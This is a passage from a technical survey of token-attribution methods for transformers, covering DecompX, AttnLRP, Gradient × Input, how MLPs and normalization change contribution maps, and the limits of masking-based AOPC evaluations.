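Their equations also assume an ungated MLP. The natural extension to a gated neuron takes the tangent in both inputs at once, which counts the product roughly twice when the gate is open. In the earlier SwiGLU example, with gate input 1, content input 2 and output 1.46, the token contributions would sum to 3.32 and the bias-like term would be $-1.86$.

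With $z$ for the vector of all logits and $z'_k$ for a word's part of it, the importance measure that Oh and Schuler use is

$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}_k=\log_2\mathrm{softmax}(z)_y-\log_2\mathrm{softmax}(z-z'_k)_y.$$

This measure takes competing tokens into account. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, with logits 3 and 1. If a word contributed 2 to the first logit and nothing to the second, subtracting that contribution lowers the first token's probability from 0.88 to 0.50, so $\Delta\mathrm{LP}$ is 0.82. If it contributed 2 to both logits, $\Delta\mathrm{LP}$ is zero. The values also add up over several predicted tokens, so the measure can cover a whole word or name.

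Oh and Schuler examined what characterized the most important context word for each of 162,882 predicted words. The best predictor was how strongly the two words are associated in ordinary text, as "wedding" is with "groom". Grammatical links came next, and reference to the same person or thing added little. When the model predicted a personal pronoun, the top-ranked word belonged to an earlier mention of the same person in only 27% of cases, compared with 37% for a simple rule that picks the most recent pronoun. Part of this result may be due to treating attention weights as fixed, which leaves out an earlier mention's effect on how much attention other words receive.

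### Forward and backward give the same scores

Both DecompX and Oh and Schuler's method carry vectors forward from the tokens to the output. Gradient-based methods start from one output and work backward. The two directions give the same token scores if the same values are held fixed.

To see why, place all the hidden vectors of a layer end to end in one row $X^\ell$ with $nd$ entries. Hold the attention weights, standard deviations and activation slopes fixed, and leave out the biases. Every step in layer $\ell$ is then linear, so the whole layer multiplies the row by some matrix $M_\ell$. The head multiplies the final row by a column $v_c$, which also includes the fixed slopes of the pooler. If $X^0_{(k)}$ is the starting row with every token except $k$ set to zero, token $k$'s contribution is

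$$y_{c\leftarrow k}=X^0_{(k)}\,M_1M_2\cdots M_L\,v_c.$$

A forward decomposition multiplies from the left. It computes $X^0_{(k)}M_1$, then $X^0_{(k)}M_1M_2$, and so on, separately for each token. A backward pass multiplies from the right, starting with $M_Lv_c$, and arrives at the single column $q=M_1\cdots M_Lv_c$. This column is the gradient of the logit with respect to the starting vectors, computed as if the fixed values were constants. The part $q_k$ that belongs to token $k$ gives

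$$y_{c\leftarrow k}=x_k^0\,q_k,$$

which is input times gradient. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so the scores are identical apart from rounding. The pooler example shows this on a small scale. The gradient with the slope held fixed is 0.48, and multiplying it by the inputs 3 and $-1$ gives 1.45 and $-0.48$ again.

Biases can return as a separate term without disturbing this result. The logit is also linear in the biases once the other values are fixed, so

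$$y_c=\sum_k x_k^0\,q_k+\sum_b b\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial b},$$

where the second sum runs over every bias in the network at every position, and the derivatives treat the same values as constants. One backward pass provides both sums.

AbsDot breaks the equality because it divides the second sum among the tokens. Its shares depend on each token's contribution vector at the point where the bias enters, and a backward pass does not compute those vectors. The shares also contain absolute values and a denominator that depends on all the tokens, so no single matrix can produce them. An exact DecompX score with biases therefore requires the forward procedure.

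### Layer-wise relevance propagation and AttnLRP

In layer-wise relevance propagation, the score that travels backward is the relevance, $R$. At a linear step with inputs $u_i$ and outputs $o_j=\sum_i u_iw_{ij}+b_j$, the proportional division described earlier gives each input

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{u_iw_{ij}}{o_j}\,R_j.$$

A token's score is the total relevance of the entries in its starting vector. The bias is part of $o_j$, so it absorbs some relevance. The token scores therefore add up exactly only in a model without biases.

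*XAI for Transformers* extended the method to transformers by holding attention weights and normalization denominators fixed. These choices, together with the identity rule for activations, are the same as in DecompX. Arras and colleagues proved that this version equals input times gradient with the fixed values treated as constants, so by the argument above, its token scores must equal those of DecompX without biases. The masking tests in the DecompX paper compare DecompX with Gradient × Input and integrated gradients but not with relevance propagation. DecompX's advantage over those gradient methods is therefore not evidence that explaining one logit requires forward propagation.

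In code, the backward version requires three replacements that leave the model's output unchanged, with brackets again marking what the software treats as constant:

$$\alpha\,v\to[\alpha]\,v,\qquad g(S)\to\Big[\frac{g(S)}{S}\Big]S,\qquad \frac{u-m(u)}{s(u)}\to\frac{u-m(u)}{[s(u)]}.$$

This approach also avoids dividing by $o_j$, which can be close to zero. Explicit implementations stabilize that division with an arbitrary small number. When Arras and colleagues implemented AttnLRP in a similar way, it ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original toolbox on BERT-base and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B.

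*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also applies its rule of splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product to attention. Half of the relevance goes to the attention weight and passes through the softmax to the queries and keys, so words get credit for influencing the attention weights.

The softmax step loses some relevance on the way. If a head has attention scores $t_j$ and weights $\alpha_j$, and weight $j$ holds relevance $R_{\alpha_j}$, then score $j$ receives

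$$R_{t_j}=t_j\Big(R_{\alpha_j}-\alpha_j\sum_l R_{\alpha_l}\Big).$$

When all the scores are zero, the head still spreads its attention evenly, but every $R_{t_j}$ is zero, so the relevance disappears. Arras and colleagues justify this by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias, which also produces an output when its inputs are zero. AttnLRP thus gives up completeness to include the route through attention.

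The main differences between these methods lie in what they treat as constant:

| Method | Attention weights | Activation | Normalization | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | Fixed | $g(S)/S$ | Fixed | Divided among tokens |
| Oh and Schuler | Fixed | $g'(S)$ | Fixed | Separate |
| Relevance propagation (2022 rules) | Fixed | $g(S)/S$ | Fixed | Separate |
| AttnLRP | Receive half the credit | $g(S)/S$ | Fixed | Separate |
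| Gradient × Input | Differentiated | $g'(S)$ | Differentiated | No credit |

*Revisiting LRP* argues that relevance methods for transformers overlook positional encoding, the information about each token's place in the text. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each word's vector, and the decomposition credits the sum to the token. Because the fixed network is linear, an analyst can multiply each vector by $q_k$ separately and report a word score and a position score. Llama instead encodes position by rotating the queries and keys. This rotation affects only the attention weights, so a method that holds those weights fixed gives position no credit.

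### Memory and computing time

The forward procedure stores a contribution vector for every pair of an output position and an input token, or $n^2d$ numbers per layer. For 512 tokens and vectors of 768 entries, as in BERT-base, that is about 201 million numbers, or 0.8 GB at 32 bits each. For 4,096 tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries, it is about 69 billion numbers, or 137 GB at 16 bits each. A program can overwrite each layer's contributions with the next layer's, so memory use doesn't have to grow with depth. In a left-to-right model, nearly half of the vectors are zero because later tokens can't contribute to earlier positions. An MLP's hidden layer is usually several times wider than these vectors, so its contributions take more memory unless the program handles a few positions at a time.

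Besides the stored values from the forward pass, a backward pass needs only one vector per position. In the larger example, these vectors take about 34 MB. *AttnLRP* reports that its method takes about as much computation as a single backward pass.

The saving applies when the analyst wants to explain one output. Three class scores take only three backward passes. But computing $\Delta\mathrm{LP}$ requires each word's contribution to every logit, and Llama 3.2 1B has 128,256 possible next tokens. Working back from each of the 2,048 entries of its final vector instead would still take 2,048 passes. A forward decomposition produces all these contributions together, along with those to every intermediate hidden vector.

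Splitting the tokens or other components into batches reduces the memory that a forward method needs but makes it slower. Jantsch and colleagues timed their backward method against DePass on Llama 3.1 8B. With short factual prompts, their method took 5 seconds and DePass took 15. With the longer passages of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, their method took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452, although both had a peak memory use of about 17 GB.

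## What contribution maps show before and after the MLP

Researchers who have a rule for dividing an MLP's output among tokens can compare a layer's contribution maps from just before and just after the MLP. Kobayashi and colleagues did this in their paper on feed-forward blocks, using integrated gradients to divide the activation function's output. They found that the MLP changes which tokens contribute most, especially in certain layers, but that the residual connection and normalization around it offset much of the change.

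### How they measured change

The study covers 13 models. Eleven are masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words. These are six sizes of BERT, three more BERT-base models with different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa. The other two, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 125 million, generate text from left to right. The study used 992 sequences from Wikipedia and 872 from SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences with sentiment labels.

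For each layer, the researchers computed a new map after every step. In BERT, the steps after the attention block are the MLP, the residual connection and the normalization. In GPT-2, the normalization comes before the MLP. Each map covers only one layer and shows the lengths of the contribution vectors.

To compare two maps of the same text, the researchers ranked all the cells of each map in a single list and computed the rank correlation $\rho$ between the lists. Their change score is $1-\rho$, averaged over texts. It is 0 if the order stays the same and 1 if the two orders are unrelated. If there are $N$ cells and cell $c$ moves by $d_c$ places, then for large $N$

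$$1-\rho\approx\frac{6}{N^2}\Big(\frac1N\sum_c d_c^2\Big).$$

A score of 0.21 therefore means that a cell typically moves by about 19% of the length of the list, since $\sqrt{0.21/6}\approx0.19$.

The score counts every cell equally. A text of 100 tokens has 10,000 cells, and reordering thousands of tiny contributions can raise the score more than a large change in the few largest ones. The score also ranks cells from all positions in a single list. If a step doubles every contribution at one position, the order of tokens at that position stays the same, but the score can still rise because those cells now rank above some cells from other positions. Normalization has this effect because it divides each position's contributions by a different standard deviation.

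### Which steps and layers change the maps most

On the Wikipedia texts, the average scores over layers were:

| Step | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Layer normalization | 0.27 (after the MLP) | 0.38 (before the MLP) |

The changes varied widely between layers, which the averages don't show. In BERT-base, the MLPs in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11 changed the maps most, and the normalizations with the largest effect were in layers 10 and 11. In GPT-2, the MLPs in the early layers changed the maps most. The other models followed the same pattern, with larger changes in the middle and late layers of the masked models and in the early layers of GPT-2 and OPT.

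Kobayashi and colleagues leave the cause of this difference to future work. It can't be identified from the models they chose, because all the masked models are post-norm and both left-to-right models are pre-norm. The difference could come from the training task, the placement of the normalization, or the smaller number of tokens a left-to-right model can use at each position.

In both models, normalization changed the maps more than the MLP did. Earlier methods such as GlobEnc already included normalization, so they accounted for the largest single change.

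Anyone repeating the measurement on a left-to-right model has to decide whether to include the cells for later tokens, which are always zero and make up almost half of the map. The paper describes ranking the whole map. But if the ranking included the zeros, the score for a long text could not exceed about 0.29, even if the MLP or the normalization reversed the order of all the other cells. GPT-2's average of 0.38 for normalization implies that the researchers left the zeros out.

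### Which token pairs the MLP amplifies

To find out what kinds of contributions grow, Kobayashi and colleagues subtracted the map before the MLP from the map after it. They first scaled each map so that every column summed to one. With $c_{ij}$ for the length of token $j$'s contribution to position $i$, the amplification score is

$$\frac{c_{ij}^{\text{after}}}{\sum_l c_{lj}^{\text{after}}}-\frac{c_{ij}^{\text{before}}}{\sum_l c_{lj}^{\text{before}}}.$$

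The researchers averaged this score over all occurrences of each pair of subwords, leaving out a position's contribution to itself and pairs that occurred only once. They then examined the 50 pairs with the highest averages in each layer.

In BERT's first layer, these pairs included "soap" contributing to "opera" and "art" contributing to "deco". In GPT-2's first layer, "stud" contributed more to "ies" and "sever" to "al", which complete the words "studies" and "several". Multiword expressions also appeared, such as "Latin America" in BERT's second layer and "rather than" in GPT-2's third. In some later layers, the MLP amplified contributions between two occurrences of the same word, such as "highway" and "highway" in BERT's eleventh layer. Other pairs are harder to interpret, such as "density" contributing to "14" in GPT-2's eighth layer.

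One of the researchers sorted the amplified pairs into seven categories, including parts of the same word, compound nouns, common expressions, named entities and repeated tokens, and also labeled 50 random pairs and 50 random pairs of adjacent tokens for comparison. The amplified pairs differed from both, so a preference for neighboring tokens does not fully explain the pattern. Results on movie reviews were similar, except for small differences in how often word fragments and repeated tokens appeared.

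The examples are convincing for the early layers, but the category counts are weaker evidence. The researchers chose the categories after looking at highly amplified pairs, and no second person checked the labels. Ranking pairs by their average score also favors rare pairs, because an average over two or three occurrences is more likely to be extreme than an average over hundreds. And the top 50 pairs are a tiny fraction of all pairs in a layer, so they don't show what an MLP does to a typical contribution.

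The scaling by columns also affects what "amplified" means. Suppose the lengths are as follows:

| | Token 1 before | Token 2 before | Token 1 after | Token 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Token 2's column goes from $(1,4)$ to $(2,4)$, so position 1's share of it rises from 0.20 to 0.33, and the pair has a positive amplification score of 0.13. But token 2's share of the contributions to position 1 falls from $1/5$ (0.20) to $2/14$ (0.14). The score measures where a token's contributions go, while most attribution methods measure which tokens contribute to a position. Scaling each row instead of each column would measure the latter, and could produce a different list of pairs.

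### Word co-occurrence

BERT-base's MLPs amplify contributions between some words that often occur together, such as "soap" and "opera", but amplification is only weakly correlated with co-occurrence overall. Kobayashi and colleagues measured co-occurrence with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. They counted words as occurring together if they were in the same Wikipedia article, sentence or stretch of 512 tokens. The rank correlation between this measure and the amplification score was 0.06 to 0.14 across the model's layers.

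This rules out co-occurrence as a general explanation for the scores, but co-occurrence may still partly explain the most amplified pairs. The correlation covers all kinds of pairs, and the MLP may hardly affect most of them. The three windows also don't account for word order or adjacency, although "soap opera" is a unit because its words appear next to each other in that order.

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) found that MLPs trained on a controlled synthetic task tend to learn simple associations, such as which word usually follows another, while attention layers focus on reasoning from the context. They saw similar differences when they disabled parts of Pythia language models. These findings are compatible with the amplification scores, despite seeming to contradict them, because Chen and colleagues examined what the MLP adds to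 the next-token prediction, whereas the amplification score measures how much of one token's information reaches another token's position. An MLP could store the fact that "opera" follows "soap" without making "soap" contribute more to the vector at "opera".

### How the residual connection offsets the MLP

The scores so far compare each map with the one immediately before it. Kobayashi and colleagues also compared the later maps with the map just before the MLP, to see how much of the MLP's effect remained. For GPT-2 they included the first normalization of the next layer, so that in both models the comparison covered the MLP, the residual connection and a normalization. The difference from the map before the MLP was large right after the MLP but much smaller after the normalization, so the map had moved back toward its earlier order.

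Part of the explanation is the size of the vectors. In most layers of BERT-base and GPT-2, the vector carried by the residual connection was more than twice as long as the MLP's output. The residual vector keeps each token's share from before the MLP, so adding it dilutes the new shares in the MLP's output. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and 1 in the same direction before the MLP, and the MLP's output contains 0.5 from the first and 1.5 from the second. Token 2 contributes more to the MLP's output, but token 1 still contributes more to the sum, by 3.5 to 2.5.

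The dilution was weaker in layers 10 and 11 of BERT and the early layers of GPT-2, which are also layers where the MLP changed the maps most. The MLP's reordering in these layers is more likely to survive the addition.

The lengths of the MLP's output and the residual vector are only a rough guide to whether a token contributes more through the MLP or through the residual connection. Two tokens can make long contributions to the MLP's output that point in opposite directions and largely cancel, so the output is short. Each contribution could then be larger than what the residual connection carries from the same token, even though the whole residual vector is much longer than the MLP's output.

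### How normalization offsets the MLP

The researchers found a second cause in the normalization weights $\gamma$. An MLP's output has a few dimensions with much larger values than the rest, and the normalization that follows tends to have small weights in those dimensions.

A few outlier dimensions can determine the order of the contributions in a map because a contribution's length depends on the squares of its entries. Suppose token 1 contributes $(2,2,2,0)$ and token 2 contributes $(1,1,1,9)$. Their lengths are 3.46 and 9.17, so token 2 ranks first. If normalization scales the dimensions by $\gamma=(1,1,1,0.1)$, and we ignore its other steps, token 2's contribution becomes $(1,1,1,0.9)$, with a length of 1.95, while token 1's stays the same. Token 1 now ranks first, although the MLP's output in the other three dimensions hasn't changed.

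For layers where the MLP had a relatively large effect, Kobayashi and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation across dimensions between $\gamma$ and the average size of the MLP's output. A negative value means the weights in $\gamma$ tend to be smaller in dimensions where the output is larger.

| Model | Correlation across these layers |
|---|---|
| BERT-large | $-0.38$ to $-0.93$ |
| BERT-base | $-0.45$ to $-0.78$ |
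| BERT-base, other seeds | $-0.48$ to $-0.74$ |
| BERT-medium | $-0.32$ to $-0.47$ |
| BERT-small | $-0.56$ to $-0.76$ |
| BERT-mini | $-0.55$ to $-0.73$ |
| BERT-tiny | $-0.71$ |
| GPT-2 | $-0.22$ to $-0.59$ |
| RoBERTa-large | $-0.02$ to $-0.28$ |
| RoBERTa-base | $0.01$ to $-0.14$ |

The relationship is clear in every BERT model but weak or absent in RoBERTa. Kobayashi and colleagues point to stronger rank correlations in RoBERTa, from $-0.46$ to $-0.56$ in RoBERTa-large. For RoBERTa-base the paper gives a range of 0.80 to $-0.94$, though the 0.80 is probably missing a minus sign. Rank correlations show that the weights generally get smaller as the outputs get larger, but they don't measure how extreme the largest outputs are. Since the proposed mechanism concerns those extremes, the evidence for it is weaker in RoBERTa than in BERT.

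The MLP's change score fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2 when the lengths were computed without the 1% of dimensions with the smallest weights, about 8 of 768. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that these outlier dimensions act as flags for a possible change in the mixture, which normalization then tends to suppress.

Alternatively, length may be a poor summary of a vector when a few dimensions are so large. The remaining 99% of dimensions can carry a great deal of information but have little influence on the length. If so, GPT-2's score of 0.02 would be the better description of what its MLPs do to the mixture in most dimensions. In either case, conclusions about the MLP's effect depend heavily on about eight numbers in each vector.

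In a pre-norm model such as GPT-2, the size of the weights is also partly arbitrary. The output of each normalization within a layer goes only to attention or to the MLP, which immediately multiplies it by a matrix $W$. Leaving out the bias,

$$\Big(\frac{u-m(u)}{s(u)}\odot\gamma\Big)W=\frac{u-m(u)}{s(u)}\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W\big),$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ is the matrix with $\gamma$ on its diagonal. We could therefore set every weight to 1 and multiply the rows of $W$ by the old weights instead. The model would compute exactly the same predictions, but normalization would no longer shrink the outlier dimensions, and both the offsetting and the score of 0.38 would probably change. In BERT this rewriting isn't possible without other changes, because the normalized vector also enters the next residual connection.

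The outliers also remain in GPT-2's running sum, because normalization changes only the copy that the next component receives, so a later layer with different weights can still use them. In BERT, normalization shrinks them in the sum itself.

### The residual formula in the appendix

One step in the published method needs checking. Let $z_{i\leftarrow j}$ be the contribution of the layer's $j$-th input to position $i$ before the MLP, and $f_{i\leftarrow j}$ its part of the MLP's output. The residual connection adds the whole vector $z_i$, which contains contributions from every token, so the contribution after the addition should be

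$$r_{i\leftarrow j}=f_{i\leftarrow j}+z_{i\leftarrow j}\quad\text{for every } j.$$

The paper's appendix instead gives

$$r_{i\leftarrow j}=\begin{cases}f_{i\leftarrow j} & \text{if } j\neq i,\\ f_{i\leftarrow i}+z_{i\leftarrow i} & \text{if } j=i.\end{cases}$$

This adds the residual only to a position's own token. The same form is correct for the first residual connection in a layer, where the added vector is the layer's $i$-th input and belongs entirely to token $i$, but by the second, attention has already mixed the tokens. An earlier version of the paper, *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Map* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023), has the same formula.

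The earlier example with $z_i=(3,1)$ shows the difference. The MLP produced $(0,4)$, all of it from token 2. If this is token 2's own position, the printed formula gives token 1 nothing and token 2 $(0,5)$. The actual vector is $(3,5)$, so the decomposition is no longer complete because it omits token 1's contribution of $(3,0)$. The formula also omits the bias that the residual connection carries.

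The experiments may have used the correct formula, since a misprint in an appendix need not appear in the code. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues say in the paper that the code is public, but on their code page they say only that the implementation for this paper will be public soon, so the page doesn't show which formula the experiments used.

Most of the main results don't depend on the answer. The scores of 0.21 and 0.15, the amplified pairs and the effect of leaving out 1% of dimensions all come from comparing maps immediately before and after the MLP. GPT-2's score of 0.38 comes from a normalization before the MLP. The comparison of vector lengths and the correlations with $\gamma$ use whole vectors, which don't have to be divided among tokens.

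If the code followed the printed formula, the change score of 0.27 for BERT's normalization and the measured return of the maps toward their earlier order may be wrong. The paper would then probably understate how much the residual connection offsets the MLP. The correct formula restores the old contributions in every cell of the map. In a text of 100 tokens, the printed formula would change only the 100 diagonal cells out of 10,000, which could alter the rank correlation by at most about 0.06.

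### Direction, redundancy and what a map can't test

Because the maps record only lengths, they miss changes in direction. If an MLP turned contributions of $(3,0)$ and $(1,0)$ into $(0,3)$ and $(0,1)$, the map would stay the same, but the next layer would receive a different vector. An MLP could also reverse the sign of one token's contribution without changing its score.

An MLP can add useful information about a token without changing how much each token contributes, so a small net change in the map doesn't show that the MLP's output is dispensable. This weakens the suggestion by Kobayashi and colleagues, who interpret the offsetting as a sign of redundant processing within the layer and connect it with studies that removed parts of transformers with little loss of performance. Kobayashi and colleagues didn't remove anything from the models, so their measurements can't show what the MLPs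 were needed for.

The maps also do not directly test GlobEnc's decision to leave out the MLP. GlobEnc includes the residual connection and normalization that follow the MLP, so a direct test would compare two maps of the whole layer, one with the MLP's contributions and one without. The score after the last normalization instead compares the finished layer with the map before the MLP, so it includes changes that normalization would have caused anyway. Masking tests can address the separate question of whether the difference matters for predictions.

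### Evidence from larger models

All 13 models have fewer than a billion parameters and ungated MLPs. No replication on larger models seems to have appeared by late 2026.

The closest follow-up, *LIG*, also studies BERT-base and finds a shift with depth from local relations between tokens to integration across the sentence. But it can't confirm or contradict the findings about amplified pairs, because it assigns the MLP's effect to attention heads. All the tokens that a head reads for a given position receive the same factor from the MLP, so the method can't show whether the MLP strengthens one of them relative to another.

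*The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) covers a model with GPT-2's architecture, Pythia-410M and, at the largest scale, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and SwiGLU MLPs. It treats tokens as points that move from layer to layer and compares how strongly attention and MLPs push them. The preliminary results suggest that MLPs dominate attention in some regions of the hidden space. This supports the view that MLPs matter in newer architectures, but the paper compares how whole vectors move and doesn't measure how the token contributions within them change.

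## Masking tests on text classifiers

Masking tests hide the tokens that an attribution ranks highest and measure how far the prediction moves. They help test whether an MLP's reweighting of tokens matters for a prediction, which a contribution map can't show. In the most direct test of MLPs, Modarressi and colleagues ran their method, DecompX, with and without the MLPs. Including them clearly improved the rankings on three of four datasets and made almost no difference on the fourth.

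### What the tests measure

The researchers used fine-tuned versions of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on four classification tasks. In SST-2, the model predicts whether a movie review is positive or negative. In MNLI, it predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. HateXplain is a hate speech dataset. The researchers hid a token by replacing it with [MASK], the token that stands for a hidden word in BERT's original training.

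The main measure is AOPC, short for area over the perturbation curve. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a review negative with probability 0.90. One attribution method ranks "dull" first and "never" second. Masking "dull" lowers the probability to 0.60, and masking both words lowers it to 0.30. The drops are 0.30 and 0.60, so the AOPC, their average, is 0.45. Another method ranks "film" first and "dull" second, and the probability falls to 0.88 and then 0.58. Its AOPC is only $(0.02+0.32)/2=0.17$. The published figures average such drops over many texts and masking levels.

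The accuracy measure uses the same masked texts but counts how often the predicted label is still correct, so a lower score is better. In the example, the first ranking leaves the label correct at one of the two masking levels and the second leaves it correct at both.

For the third measure, the researchers keep only the top-ranked tokens of each text, called a rationale, and train a new classifier on these shortened texts. They score the rationales by how well this classifier performs. The shortened texts are not unusual inputs for the new classifier because it was trained on them, but it is not the model that the attribution was meant to explain. It could perform well by using a word that the original classifier ignored.

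### Results with and without the MLP

The table gives the AOPC when the top-ranked tokens are masked:

| Dataset | Full DecompX | Without the MLP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.133 |
| MNLI | 0.703 | 0.601 | 0.102 |
| HateXplain | 0.612 | 0.546 | 0.066 |
| QNLI | 0.453 | 0.452 | 0.001 |

Leaving out the MLP lowers the score by about a fifth on SST-2, a seventh on MNLI and a tenth on HateXplain. On QNLI the difference is negligible, and the version without the MLP does slightly better on the accuracy measure. The reason is unclear. Both QNLI and MNLI require the model to compare two sentences, which depends largely on attention, yet the MLP made a large difference on MNLI.

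Modarressi and colleagues also added the MLP to GlobEnc, their earlier method, which combines layers by rollout. This raised the AOPC by only 0.005 to 0.035, depending on the dataset. The MLP's token contributions therefore seem much more useful in a method that carries whole vectors to a class score than in one that multiplies their lengths.

The original evaluation of GlobEnc could not have revealed this, partly because it did not include a version with the MLP. Modarressi and colleagues compared GlobEnc's token rankings with those from gradient saliency (the length of each token's Gradient × Input vector) and found average rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.78 on SST-2, MNLI and HateXplain. Agreement between two attribution methods also doesn't show that either describes the model correctly.

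### What the ablation removes

An ablation can remove an MLP from the calculation in several ways. In the public demo code for DecompX, Hugging Face's *modeling bert*, the model itself still runs the MLP. With the MLP switched off, the code sends each contribution straight to the second normalization, which still uses the standard deviation of the full vector. Apart from the biases, this is GlobEnc's approximation applied to whole vectors. If the experiments used the same code, the ablated contributions lack everything that the MLP added to the vector. The gap carries over to later layers, each of which leaves out another MLP output.

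The drop of 0.133 on SST-2 therefore combines two effects. The MLP changes how much each token contributes, and it adds new information to the vector, some of which the classifier may need. A useful control would keep the MLP's output but divide it among tokens in proportion to the lengths of their contributions before the MLP. The contributions would then be complete but contain no neuron-level information about which token caused what. A score close to 0.627 would mean that most of the drop comes from the missing MLP output, while a score close to 0.494 would mean that the division among tokens matters more.

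Removing one of two components that offset each other can also do more damage than removing both. For example, GlobEnc's correlation with gradient saliency on SST-2 was 0.73 with neither normalization and 0.77 with both, but $-0.21$ with only the first. The MLP and the normalization after it may form a similar pair, since the normalization often shrinks the dimensions in which the MLP's output is largest. The ablation removes the MLP but keeps the normalization weights that compensate for it.

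Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the activation setting, because the code supports both the proportional rule and a tangent rule that divides the intercept among the tokens.

### The head and the biases

Dropping the classification head had a much larger effect than dropping the MLP. On SST-2, the AOPC fell from 0.627 to 0.288. However, this ablation also changes how the method ranks tokens. Without class scores from the head, it ranks them by the unsigned lengths of their contribution vectors.

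Suppose a classifier labels a review positive, and the words "great", "film" and "dull" have scores of 3, 0.5 and $-2.5$ for that class. Ranking by signed score puts "dull" last, so masking the top two words leaves only evidence against the predicted class. Ranking by absolute value puts "dull" second, so masking the top two words also removes the strongest evidence against the prediction, and the probability of the positive class may rise again.

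The AOPC of 0.627 on SST-2 suggests that the sign of a token's contribution matters a great deal there. A probability can't exceed 1, so an average drop of 0.627 leaves the predicted class with at most 0.373 on average and the other class with at least 0.627. Masking the top-ranked tokens therefore removed the evidence for the prediction and also pushed the model toward the opposite label. A method that masks opposing words last has a clear advantage in this test.

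Ranking tokens by the absolute values of their class scores would separate the two effects, because it would keep the head but discard the signs. Testing a version with neither the head nor the MLP would also show how much the MLP matters without the head. If it made little difference, the MLP's benefit would come mainly from its effect on the directions the classifier uses.

Removing the biases raised the AOPC on SST-2 slightly, from 0.627 to 0.635. This supports the view that AbsDot does little to improve rankings. Relevance propagation with the 2022 rules gives the same token scores as DecompX without biases, so it should also reach 0.635 on the same model.

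### Comparisons with other methods

Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX consistently outperformed the gradient-based and vector-based methods they tested. But the comparison with integrated gradients was uneven, because they scored each token for that method by the length of its attribution vector. Integrated gradients gives each entry of a token's starting vector a signed attribution, and the sum of these attributions is the token's share of the class score. If two entries receive 2 and $-2$, the sum is 0 but the length is 2.83. Length is also never negative, so evidence against a class looks like support for it, while DecompX kept its signs. The MLP ablation doesn't have this problem because both versions of DecompX use signed class scores.

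Later tests by other groups had more mixed results. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compared eight attribution methods on twelve fine-tuned models. DecompX did best on longer Yelp reviews. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to MNLI, integrated gradients and LIME seemed to do better. LIME masks random groups of words and fits a simple linear model to the results.

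The test somewhat favored integrated gradients and LIME, because Edin and colleagues used mask tokens as the baseline for integrated gradients and as the replacement in LIME, and then measured AOPC with mask tokens too. DecompX uses neither a baseline nor masked text. Edin and colleagues mention a related criticism, that masking metrics are themselves a kind of attribution method and may give better scores to methods that resemble them.

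Factors other than signs also affect how well integrated gradients performs. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021), it did far worse than LIME on SNLI, even with signed sums and a mask-token baseline. Masking the tokens selected with integrated gradients lowered the predicted class's probability by 34 percentage points, compared with 82 for LIME. A weak result for integrated gradients in one study therefore does not reliably predict how it would perform in another.

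A separate test raises doubts about whether an attribution method must include the MLPs and the head to perform well. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) compared six methods on SST-2 with a classifier based on BigBird-RoBERTa. The best three were DecompX with the head, DecompX without it, and ALTI, which includes neither the head nor the MLPs. The study used a different model and scoring from the DecompX paper, and it didn't test DecompX with the MLPs removed.

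### Masked texts are unusual inputs

A classifier fine-tuned on ordinary sentences has rarely or never classified text full of [MASK] tokens. If masking lowers the probability it assigns to a class, the masked tokens may have been important evidence for that class, or the classifier may only be responding to unusual input.

Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier trained on the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always produces the same input, [MASK], which never appeared in its training data. The classifier's output for [MASK] depends largely on the original model and on random choices in training, yet every attribution score based on masking would depend on that output.

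One study compared five ways of hiding tokens by applying each to random tokens and measuring how much accuracy fell. Replacing tokens with [MASK] and blocking attention to them reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on SST-2, replacing a token's vector with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using [MASK]. The DecompX experiments used one of the milder methods.

Hase and colleagues also trained classifiers on both normal and masked texts, so that masked texts would be familiar to them. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, but masking sets of tokens chosen by random search lowered the predicted probability by up to 24 points less than in ordinary classifiers.

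An ablation is less exposed to this problem than a single score, because both versions of DecompX are tested on the same model with the same mask token. But the size of the difference between them can still depend on whether the model was trained on masked texts. On SNLI, LIME led integrated gradients by 48 points in ordinary classifiers and by 32 in those trained on masked texts.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports similar evidence from a newer decision model, Tev1-0.8B, after testing attributions on 100 examples. Replacing words with [MASK] instead of deleting them lowered one method's score from 0.664 to 0.598 and another's from 0.658 to 0.584, but both still beat simpler methods. The sign of the MLP effect in DecompX is therefore probably more reliable than its exact size. Repeating the ablation on classifiers trained with masked texts would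 test this.

Another option is to edit the text so that it still looks natural. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) does this for language models. Hong and colleagues use ordinary masking to test DePass on language models.

### What AOPC can and can't compare

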